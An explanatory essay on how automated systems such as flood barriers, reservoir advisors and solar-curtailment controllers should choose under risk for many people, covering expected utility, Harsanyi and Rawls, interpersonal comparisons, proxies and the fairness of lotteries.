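# How AI systems should decide under risk and uncertainty when they act for society

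## What a program needs in order to choose for many people

Social decision-making under uncertainty means choosing an action for a group of people when nobody knows how it will affect each of them. Governments have always had to do this, and engineers now hand part of the work to software. Programs ration capacity on electricity grids, steer cars, advise on reservoir releases and close storm barriers, often without a person approving each choice. Decision theory and welfare economics both bear on how such a program should decide. Decision theory studies choice when outcomes are uncertain, mostly for a single person, and welfare economics studies how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

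Decision theory and the theory of social welfare developed largely apart. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato observe that the classical works on social welfare leave out uncertainty and assume that everyone knows, and agrees on, what they are trading. The economist John Harsanyi was the early exception, using decision theory to build a social ranking in two papers in the 1950s. Uncertainty was still neglected decades later. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites a leading 1980 textbook of public economics that mentions it only a few times, in passing. The paper dates a sustained research program on planning under uncertainty to the past twenty-five years.

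In the 1990s the Netherlands built the Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates, each 210 metres wide, that shields the province of Zuid-Holland from the North Sea. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs it, the barrier closes automatically when forecasts put the water more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A human team watches and can step in. CGI, the company that built the software that makes the decision, says the responsible ministry put a program in charge because it judged a computer safer, on the grounds that a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions. CGI calls that figure scientifically proven, but it is hard to believe for human decisions in general.

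Other systems only advise. In Ningbo, in eastern China, software recommends how much water to release from reservoirs and updates its advice every five minutes, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026). The operators have to leave enough room in the reservoirs for floodwater without releasing so much that the city could run short of water after the storm.

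### How this differs from a private choice

Unlike a person choosing for themselves, a program does not suffer from its own mistakes, and it cannot be held responsible for them either. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses systems that decide without continuous human input but lack the kind of agency that would make them morally responsible. Such a program acts for principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it chooses. A program that controls a flood gate may have thousands of them.

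They also have to share one decision. A cautious household can buy more insurance than its neighbour, but it cannot have the gates shut while the neighbour has them open. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies this constraint in a formal model where several principals delegate to one agent, who must follow a common strategy. In one example, two principals receive identical rewards and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. The strategy with the highest social welfare is one that neither would pick alone.

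The program also usually cannot ask people what they care about. There is no time for a poll during a storm, for example. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, that people may also withhold their true costs for privacy, or misreport them when the allocation depends on the report. Operators of regulated infrastructure often have to rely on criteria that outsiders can verify, so they could not use much of what people would say about themselves. The designer therefore works with a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about.

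A Danish case shows how rough a proxy can be. Fourteen gates at Hvide Sande separate Ringkøbing Fjord from the North Sea, and the Danish Coastal Authority wants fish to be able to pass. No equipment at the site detects whether they do. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the authority instead uses the time the gates stand open. A program could therefore maximize open hours without helping the fish.

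### The flood gates

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam during a storm. If it keeps the gates shut, there is a 1% chance that the water breaks through and destroys 1,000 homes; otherwise, no homes are lost. If it opens them, the released water will certainly destroy 15 homes.

Each option is a prospect, meaning a list of possible outcomes with any known probabilities. The simplest way to compare prospects is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results for each prospect.

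- Hold: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 homes
- Open: 1 × 15 = 15 homes

The program should hold if it ranks options by expected value alone, which is what it means to be risk neutral. Holding loses 10 homes on average, but in any single storm it loses either none or 1,000.

The sum also rests on four assumptions: that losing 1,000 homes is exactly 1,000 times as bad as losing one, that the 1% is accurate, that it doesn't matter who lives in the homes, and that one storm can be considered on its own. Each belongs to a different part of the theory.

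### Utility, and how much caution to show

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The philosopher John Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use the word ambiguously. They sometimes use utility to measure how good a person's situation really is, and sometimes only to represent preferences, so that whatever the person prefers gets the higher number.

To choose under uncertainty, a program needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. The standard method for measuring this uses gambles, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. For example, an analyst could assign "no homes lost" a utility of 0 and "1,000 homes lost" a utility of −1, then ask the planner responsible for the gates what chance of losing 1,000 homes, with no loss otherwise, would be exactly as bad as losing 15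 homes for certain.

One planner answers 1.5%. For this planner, losing 15 homes has a utility of −0.015, in proportion to the number of homes. Holding has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01, which is better, so the program should hold. A second planner dreads the destruction of a whole town and answers 0.5%. Losing 15 homes then has a utility of only −0.005, which is better than the −0.01 for holding, so the program should open the gates. The planners agree on every fact and probability but disagree about whether losing 1,000 homes is more than 100 times as bad as losing 15, and a flood model cannot settle that disagreement.

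Both planners maximize expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ)

Why should anyone rank prospects by this formula? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. It starts from preferences over prospects with known probabilities and places four conditions, or axioms, on them:

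- Completeness: the decision-maker can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two options does not reverse their ranking.

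A decision-maker's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they always rank prospects by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of its zero and its unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem derives the utilities and the formula from the conditions, but the probabilities are given with the options. The decision-maker need not be risk neutral about homes.

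Continuity is a stronger requirement than it looks, because it implies that no outcome is so terrible that a decision-maker would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a minute chance of being run over. Independence is more heavily criticized. A companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to expected utility: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The last two matter most for the flood gates.

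### How sure is the 1%?

The 1% chance of a breach is an estimate, perhaps based on flood records, a computer model of the dam and an engineer's judgement. If the true chance is 1.5%, holding and opening have the same expected loss of 15 homes, so an underestimate of half a percentage point is enough to remove the case for holding. If the engineers can say only that the chance is between 0.5% and 3%, the expected loss from holding is between 5 and 30 homes, and comparing expected losses no longer shows which option is better.

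Uncertainty means not knowing which outcome an action will have. Risk is uncertainty in which the probability of each outcome is known, as at a roulette table. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix a single probability for each outcome, as with the engineers' range.

Economists use these words differently. Mongin and Pivato explain that economists say "risk" when the problem gives the probabilities, and "uncertainty" when it doesn't and each person has to supply subjective ones, as people do when they bet on a horse race. Economists reserve "ambiguity" for newer theories that represent a person's beliefs by a whole set of probabilities. In everyday speech, a risk is the possibility of a loss.

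The economists' distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty" goes back to Frank Knight in 1921. The best-known account of choice with subjective probabilities is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage describes an option as an assignment of outcomes to states of the world, without any probabilities. At the dam there might be two states, "the dam would withstand the water" and "the dam would give way". Holding assigns no loss to the first state and 1,000 lost homes to the second, while opening assigns 15 lost homes to both. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences over such options satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a utility function and a single, definite probability for each state. He thus derived the probabilities as well as the utilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given.

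A person's preferences between bets can reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. An engineer who is indifferent between winning a prize if a dam fails and winning the same prize on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance has, in effect, put the chance of the dam failing at 1%.

Savage's result concerns consistency, so an engineer can satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about the dam. A program with many principals faces a further difficulty because subjective probabilities typically differ from person to person. If upstream residents put the chance of a breach at 0.2% and downstream residents put it at 5%, each group can be consistent by Savage's standard, but the program still needs some basis for its decision.

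### Whose homes?

To choose for everyone, the program needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that turns the utilities of all affected people into one number for society. Economists usually write it as W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), with one utility for each of n people. One such rule adds up the utilities, and another uses only the lowest.

Such a rule has to take into account who bears the risk, which the totals of 10 and 15 homes don't show. If the 15 homes are among the 1,000, holding exposes every household to the same 1% chance of losing their home, while opening puts the whole loss on 15 households and frees the other 985 from danger. If the 15 homes are elsewhere, on ground that a breach wouldn't reach, opening takes the homes of people who were never in danger to protect others who were. The expected losses are the same in both cases, but few people would think the two choices morally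 alike.

A program that adds up people's utilities also has to put them on a common scale, and people's choices alone do not determine that scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays, and every gamble between them, the same way. For one person the holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from quite bad to bad. Their preferences would not reveal this difference. Two households could likewise make identical choices about flood insurance even though losing a home would ruin one and inconvenience the other. The program could count homes instead of adding utilities, but it would then be assuming that every home matters equally.

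Real specifications contain judgements of this kind, though seldom under the name "social welfare function". At Hvide Sande, any controller must first meet the safety requirements, which include keeping the fjord between 0 and 25 centimetres above the reference height. It may consider fish migration, wear on the gates and waiting boats only after that, and these conflict, because closing the gates for an incoming boat shortens the time in which fish can pass. Putting safety strictly first is a substantive judgement about what the fjord is for, because it means that no improvement in fish migration can justify letting the water rise even a centimetre above the limit.

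### How often does the choice recur?

A gate program has to decide repeatedly, so it follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet. The Maeslant rule is a short policy. Kristjansen and colleagues have a computer learn a longer one, a function from each state of the fjord to an action, with ten minutes between actions. Their program plans three days ahead and learns a new policy whenever a new weather forecast arrives, at least six hours after the last one. Human operators still run the real gates, but in simulation the learned policies met the safety requirements, which a simpler baseline controller did not, and did about as well as the baseline on the other goals.

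The example looks different over 100 such storms, each independent of the others, with the town rebuilt after any disaster. Always opening the gates means losing 1,500 homes for certain, while always holding means losing 1,000 on average, with a 63% chance of at least one breach. A planner who would open the gates in any single storm, for fear of the 1% chance of a breach, may hesitate to open them every time, because the certain loss over 100 storms is larger than the loss from a single breach. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma argues that wherever there is risk, it can make an important difference whether choices are framed one at a time or all together.

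### People, chances and moments in time

A program that chooses for many people must therefore combine the interests of different people, the different ways events may turn out, and effects at different times. Philosophers had already studied much the same problem. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) examines how goods across people, states of nature and time make up overall goodness.

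Hall and colleagues express the three dimensions as three operations in a formula and point out that the order of these operations can change which policy comes out best. If the program adds up everyone's utilities, averages over chance and adds over time, any order gives the same result. The order matters if the program ranks policies only by how the worst-off household fares. It could average each household's losses over all possible outcomes and then find the household with the worst average, or it could find the worst-off household in each outcome and then average those households' losses.

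## Combining the interests of different people

The utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's utilities, is easy to program, but the philosophers who introduced it gave hardly any reason for adding utilities rather than combining them in some other way. A planner who cared more about badly off people could, for example, take the square root of each person's utility before adding, so that gains to the worst off counted for more. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad that an act does to each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify the sum. John Harsanyi offered an argument for it in 1955.

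### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person maximizes expected utility.
- Society's preferences over the same prospects satisfy these axioms too.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society, and if some people prefer one of them while nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well.

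It follows that society's utility for any prospect p is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The sum comes from the way expected utility handles mixtures of prospects, not from any premise about addition. If a household upstream of the dam gets the same expected utility from two prospects, and so does a household downstream, then both households are indifferent between the prospects. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the two households' expected utilities, U₁ and U₂.

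If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each household's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two. Society also maximizes expected utility, so its utility must be halfway too. The same reasoning applies to other probabilities, and only a weighted sum of the households' utilities plus a constant meets this requirement for all of them. The minimum fails, for example, because it is 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but ½ for their midpoint, (½, ½).

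Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies that a society that weights two people equally must be indifferent between giving one of them a benefit outright and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. The theorem no longer holds when people assign different probabilities to the same events.

Even where Harsanyi's theorem applies, it doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. A planner who counts an upstream household a hundred times as much as a downstream one satisfies every premise. The weights also have no meaning apart from the units of utility, since doubling a household's utilities and halving its weight changes no decision. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make all the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points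 but concedes that the theorem supports weighted utilitarianism at most.

### The impartial observer, and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi had another argument, first sketched in 1953, that does produce equal weights. Imagine an observer who has to rank prospects for society with an equal chance of turning out to be any of its n members, including that person's circumstances and tastes. If the observer maximizes expected utility, the value of a prospect is the average of everyone's utilities:

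W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + U₂(p) + … + Uₙ(p))

Suppose a breach would destroy 1,000 homes, including the 15 that opening the flood gates would destroy. An observer who is equally likely to belong to any of those 1,000 households has a 1% chance of losing a home if the gates stay shut and a 1.5% chance if they open. If only homes matter, the observer wants the gates shut.

Mongin and Pivato point out that an observer who sets aside all personal preferences seems to give up their identity, so it becomes unclear who is making the judgement. They also cite Prasanta Pattanaik's 1968 objection that the observer needs some attitude to risk, but that attitude is personal, so different observers will arrive at different rankings.

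John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. Rawls places the people who choose society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences but not the historical circumstances of their own society. Rawls denied that they should treat this ignorance as an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow only inequalities that benefit the worst-off (the difference principle). Economists usually reduce this principle to maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

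Maximising average utility and maximin can lead to very different choices. If three people have utility levels of 2, 9 and 9, the average is about 6.7. If all three are at 3, the average is only 3, but this outcome is better under maximin because its lowest level is higher. Under maximin, a small gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the others, as long as they don't fall below that person's level. Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that such a rule leads to absurd decisions.

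Maximin also violates the stronger form of the Pareto principle used in the aggregation theorem, a criticism that *Original Position Arguments* traces to Amartya Sen. Maximin ranks (3, 3, 3) and (3, 9, 9) as equally good, although two people are far better off in the second outcome and nobody is worse off. Leximin, a common repair, compares the second worst-off people if the worst-off are equally well off in both outcomes, then the third, and so on.

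Much of the debate has been about whether Rawls may deny the parties probabilities. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that they would not choose the difference principle even without probabilities. But Rawls did not want his case to rest entirely on a theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) gives reasons for maximin as a standard of equity that do not depend on the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He calls the standard and the rule "very different things". The distinction matters for a program, which can give priority to the worst-off household while using ordinary probabilities for the flood, or prepare for the worst flood while counting all households equally.

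Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality rather than decision theory. Harsanyi's use of equal probabilities expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. This seems right, and it weakens both arguments, because the veil of ignorance cannot be neutral evidence for either rule if choosing its assumptions is already a moral choice.

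### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences over prospects. Bentham wanted to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Sen objected that these could be different quantities, in which case Harsanyi had shown only that society's utility is a sum of individual utilities, not that it is a sum of welfare.

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem with money. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. Any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for this person must then satisfy

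U(500) − U(0) > U(1,000) − U(500)

The inequality is only a restatement of the person's preference. It doesn't show that the first $500 does the person more good than the next $500 would, because the person might benefit equally from both amounts and simply dislike gambling.

This gap can change society's decision. Suppose welfare could be measured independently, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility were the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people welfare levels of 1 and 9, and another gives both 4. Bentham's sum of welfare is 10 for the first outcome and 8 for the second, so the unequal outcome is better. Harsanyi's sum of utilities, with equal weights, is 1 + 3 = 4 for the first and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second, so the outcomes tie. The rule Harsanyi called utilitarianism would then favour the worse-off.

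Harsanyi never really answered this. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of using the utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them a measure of welfare, which he described as an elaborate "camouflage operation". Sen held that people can know their views about welfare by introspection, whether or not those views show up in choices between gambles.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a better reply on Harsanyi's behalf. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no uncertainty by the sum of people's welfare. They then assume this ranking can be extended to uncertain prospects in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises.

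If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, a utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare can override a unanimous preference. For example, two people might face a choice between a welfare level of 4 each for certain and a coin toss that gives both of them 0 or both of them 9. Each person prefers the certain outcome, because its utility is 2 and the expected utility of the toss is 1.5. The utilitarian would choose the toss, because its expected total welfare is 9 rather than 8.

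Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that no other extension removes every such conflict. Under some technical conditions, such as enough variety in how outcomes affect people, the utilitarian can satisfy the premises only if each person's welfare is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. In the proof, society's utility has to be both a function of total welfare and a sum of separate functions of each person's welfare, and only straight-line functions can be both. Anyone who still wants to distinguish welfare from utility must give up either the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects or expected utility, as some egalitarians already do.

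Greaves goes further and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". On this view, "well-being" did not refer to any particular numerical scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but saying that one improvement was twice as large as another had no definite meaning. Harsanyi's proposal gave the word a precise meaning, so there was no earlier quantity for him to get wrong. Not everyone accepts such replies. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory but does not think this settles the matter in Harsanyi's favor.

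Fleurbaey and Mongin's result makes it harder to defend a distinction between welfare and utility, but an engineer would still need a way to compare welfare between people. Even if each person's preferences over gambles measured their welfare perfectly, they would measure it on that person's own scale.

### What a designer can compare

Economists have long been uneasy about comparing different people's utility. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Ng writes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many economists still reject such comparisons, although questions about distribution require them.

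Hall and colleagues turn this into a design procedure. They work with costs, so lower numbers are better, and write Jᵢ(x) for the cost of outcome x to person i. They require the social ranking to satisfy the Pareto principle, to be robust to tiny errors in the costs, and to rank any two outcomes using only people's costs for those two outcomes (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If there are at least three outcomes, these conditions imply that a single function of people's costs gives the whole ranking.

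To determine which function to use, the designer has to say what the cost figures mean. Any change to the figures that preserves everything the designer claims to know must leave the social ranking unchanged. Hall and colleagues examine four possible claims about what the figures mean.

Suppose a designer can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Squaring everyone's costs then loses no information, but it can change which outcome has the lower total. Costs of (1, 8) and (5, 5) sum to 9 and 10, while their squares sum to 65 and 50. The designer therefore has no basis for using the sum. Minimizing the largest cost selects (5, 5) both times, but rules that use another fixed place in the order, such as the median, are also unaffected by squaring. Hall and colleagues add an equity requirement that moving cost from a worse-off person to a better-off one, without reversing their order, must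 never count as a change for the worse. If the rule also treats everyone alike, only maximin remains, which for costs means minimizing the largest.

A designer may instead know how each person's own costs compare across outcomes but have no common scale between people. Then the only rules left are dictatorships, which follow one person's costs and ignore everyone else's. If the rule must treat people alike, there is none at all. The way out is to relax independence and let the ranking also depend on a fixed benchmark x°, such as no service, that is worse for everyone than the outcomes under comparison. The designer can then maximize the product of people's savings relative to the benchmark:

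(J₁(x°) − J₁(x)) × (J₂(x°) − J₂(x)) × … × (Jₙ(x°) − Jₙ(x))

Nash welfare, named after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, ranks options by the product of people's benefits. Suppose two people save $2 and $6 under one option and $4 each under another. The products are 12 and 16. Measuring the first person's savings in cents multiplies both products by 100, so the second option still ranks higher. The sums are tied at 8 when both people's savings are in dollars, but the same change of units breaks the tie.

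If the designer can compare changes in cost between people but not levels of cost, adding a constant to all of one person's costs must not change the decision. This rules out maximin, because the constant could change who is worst off. It leaves a weighted sum, which is also Harsanyi's formula, but here it follows from a claim about measurement rather than from expected utility. The weights can reflect priority rights or the number of people a customer represents.

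A designer who can compare both the levels of different people's costs and the changes in them has the most freedom. The social cost is then the mean cost plus a term that depends on how far each person's cost lies from the mean. One version moves gradually from the utilitarian sum to maximin as the designer raises a parameter from 0 to 1. Another uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same cost.

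The Gini index is dangerous on its own. Hall and colleagues compare two outcomes in which two people bear costs of (1, 2) and (3, 3). The index is ⅙ for the first outcome and 0 for the second, so a program that minimized it would choose (3, 3), which is worse for both people. Combining the index with the mean avoids this. The formula

mean cost × (1 + γ × Gini index), with γ between 0 and 1,

gives (1, 2) a social cost of at most 1.5 × (1 + ⅙) = 1.75, well below the 3 for (3, 3).

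Anyone who builds such an index must also decide what to equalize. Manski gives a medical example in which a treatment works better for some groups than for others. Treating every group at the same rate then leaves some groups less healthy than others, so equalizing health requires treating them at different rates.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, offer another method that doesn't need a common scale. It gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. They derive this rule from Harsanyi's premises, equal treatment of people, and a weakened form of independence, which together determine the weights that Harsanyi left open.

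The result depends on which alternatives set the scale. In an example from the economist David Pearce, option x gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each and leaves a fifth child to die of an illness. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only these two options set the scale, x scores 1 for each of the four children and 0 for the fifth, so it wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers conceivable alternatives in which one of the other children dies, having one toy fewer barely lowers a child's score, so y wins with a total of nearly 5 to x's 4.

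Hall and colleagues distrust scaling of this kind because it is easy to manipulate. In their example, outcomes with costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2) tie when a third outcome has costs of (3, 3). Changing the third outcome's costs to (1, 8) breaks the tie, though the other two outcomes are unchanged. An operator could therefore influence a program's decisions by adding an extreme option that nobody would choose. But the kindergarten example shows that considering only the available options can be far worse. A designer who uses this method should at least fix the list of alternatives in advance and publish it.

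### Cutting solar output

Hall and colleagues apply their procedure to solar power. When panels produce more than the lines can carry, the grid operator has to make some owners curtail (cut) their output. In California, operators curtail about 9% of the potential output of new large solar plants. Engineers have proposed several rules for sharing out the cuts, often without justifying the rules.

Suppose owners A and B can each produce 6 kilowatts. B is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt uses up twice as much of the available capacity, so the accepted amounts must satisfy A + 2B ≤ 6. Three common rules then give very different results:

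| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize total curtailment (utilitarian) | 6 kW | 0 kW | 6 kW |
| Proportional fairness (Nash) | 3 kW | 1.5 kW | 4.5 kW |
| Minimize the largest curtailment (maximin) | 2 kW | 2 kW | 4 kW |

There is a policy argument for each rule. Some laws tell operators to use as much renewable energy as possible, which favours the first rule. Others forbid discrimination in access to the grid, which favours equal cuts. Proportional fairness never shuts an owner off completely, so it may reassure people considering investing in panels.

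The comparability claims behind them are easier to check. Minimizing total curtailment is utilitarian only if each lost kilowatt costs every owner the same, as it might for owners of identical rooftop systems on the same tariff. If a lost kilowatt costs B three times as much as it costs A, the utilitarian answer reverses, and the operator should accept nothing from A and 3 kilowatts from B.

An operator who cannot find out each owner's θ can use Nash welfare, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark. Each owner's saving is then θ times the power accepted. Nash welfare multiplies the owners' savings together, so the θs only scale the product, and the answer stays at 3 and 1.5 kilowatts. Maximin suits an operator who can tell which owner suffers more but not by how much. If θ is the same for both owners, maximin gives equal cuts.

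Hall and colleagues want designers to state in the specification which weights they chose and why, for example "we adopt equal weights because all owners have identical installations and face the same tariff". An owner whose output the program cuts to zero could then dispute that specific reason.

But their scheme treats a comparison as either available or not, and many operators will be somewhere in between. An operator who doesn't know the θs, but has no reason to expect a higher one for A than for B, could assume that they are equal on average, as Harsanyi's observer would. The operator would then minimize total curtailment, which would shut B off. So not knowing the θs justifies Nash welfare only if the operator also declines to guess them.

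### When a proxy is good enough

All of this assumes that the program knows people's costs, at least on some scale. In practice it has only a proxy, such as a meter reading. Hall and colleagues call a proxy consistent if it gives the same social ranking as the true costs under every rule that the designer's comparability claim allows. With s for the proxy, J for the true costs and C for the social cost function, this means that for any two outcomes x and y,

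C(J(x)) ≤ C(J(y)) exactly when C(s(x)) ≤ C(s(y))

The more a designer claims to be able to compare different people's costs, the more accurate the proxy has to be. For a weighted sum, the proxy may add a different constant to each person's true costs and multiply everyone's costs by the same number, but in general it may not differ in any other way. For Nash welfare, the proxy may multiply each person's true saving by a different number. It may even distort savings, for example by squaring them, provided it distorts everyone's in the same way.

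When a grid operator has to limit solar output, the amount each owner exports can serve as a proxy for that owner's benefit. Owners first use their panels to avoid buying electricity, then to consume more themselves, and sell what is left. The operator cannot see what the power is worth inside the home, but it doesn't need to if the benchmark is the point at which an owner exports nothing. Beyond that point, each exported kilowatt is worth as much to the owner as the one before. The owner's true saving over the benchmark is therefore an unknown multiple of the metered exports, which is enough to compare options by Nash welfare. The proxy stops working if the cuts are so deep that owners lose power they would have used themselves.

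The operator can't run this test on data because the true costs are unknown. It has to rely on an argument about how people use the resource, as it does here. Open hours at Hvide Sande would need a similar argument, for example that fish pass at much the same rate by day and by night. When a proxy fails, Hall and colleagues suggest measuring something better, moving the benchmark or making a weaker claim about what can be compared.

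## Fair chances or fair outcomes

Even a designer who could measure everyone's losses perfectly would have to decide whether a fair chance has value in itself. Suppose a canal is about to overflow, and a program can relieve it only by flooding Ann's farm or Bob's. The farms are alike and their owners are equally well off. Each owner has a utility of 1 if their farm stays dry and 0 if it floods. The program could flood Bob's farm or toss a fair coin to choose between the two. Exactly one farm floods either way, so both options have an expected total utility of 1. A utilitarian program therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss, though many people would still insist on it.

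This is Diamond's objection to Harsanyi's theorem, with a harm in place of a benefit, but the intuition is much older. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". Protection against bias would be a reason to use a lottery even if fair chances had no value of their own.

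### The axiom that the coin breaks

A program that treats the owners alike ranks flooding Bob's farm and flooding Ann's farm equally. The independence axiom then requires the two options to stay equal if each is replaced by a 50% chance of itself and a 50% chance of flooding Bob's farm. The first option still floods Bob's farm for certain, while the second becomes the coin toss between the two farms. So the toss must rank equal to flooding Bob's farm, and anyone who strictly prefers the toss violates independence.

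Giving up independence does not by itself allow a planner to prefer the coin toss. Mongin and Pivato consider a planner who accepts only statewise dominance, the much weaker principle that a prospect is better if it gives the better result however events turn out. The toss ends in P or Q, which the planner ranks equally, so with a continuity assumption the toss is again exactly as good as P. A planner who prefers the toss must therefore care about something besides the utilities people end up with.

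Harsanyi kept the axioms, replying to Diamond in 1975 that people who act for society should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argues that the axioms are "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question. Both sides want planners to be rational but disagree about whether rationality requires the independence axiom when fairness is at stake.

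Harsanyi also doubted that an artificial lottery adds anything to the luck already in people's lives, and asked why it should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". For example, few would think it fairer to reallocate genes among people at random than to leave them where they are. Epstein and Segal agree with him about the genes. In their model, a lottery improves matters only if society ranks the options equally, and society may no longer rank them equally once a fair natural lottery has taken place. But natural lotteries are often unfair. A family may own the lower-lying farm because it could not afford a better one, and this does not justify flooding that farm.

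### Judging by people's prospects

The ex ante view judges a decision by each person's prospects before chance settles the matter. An ex ante egalitarian works out everyone's expected utility first and then applies a function that gives extra weight to low values, such as the sum of square roots:

W = √(Ann's expected utility) + √(Bob's expected utility)

Flooding Bob's farm scores √1 + √0 = 1. The coin scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, so the program should toss it.

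Epstein and Segal derive a different function from axioms. They replace independence with two conditions on prospects that society ranks equally. Mixing two such prospects in the ratio 1:2 must be exactly as good as mixing them 2:1, and if some people prefer one prospect and some the other, an even lottery between them must be strictly better than either. Together with Pareto and continuity conditions, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of expected utilities. A symmetric version for two people is

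W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1.

Flooding Bob's farm scores λ and tossing the coin scores (1 + λ)/2, which is higher whenever λ is below 1. The gap shrinks as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, the formula is the square of total utility, so it ranks prospects as a utilitarian would.

The main problem with the ex ante view is that the program would never act on the result of the coin toss. If Bob loses, flooding Bob's farm now scores 1 by the square-root formula and another toss scores 1.41, so the program should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the program keeps tossing until the canal overflows.

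Defenders of the ex ante view reply that the chance Bob has already had still counts. Epstein and Segal have the planner judge each later choice as part of the whole plan. Tossing once and accepting the result gives each owner a 50% chance of a dry farm. Tossing once, and again if Bob loses, gives Bob a 75% chance and Ann 25%, which scores only about 1.37 (√0.75 + √0.25). Tossing once is therefore the better plan, even after Bob has lost.

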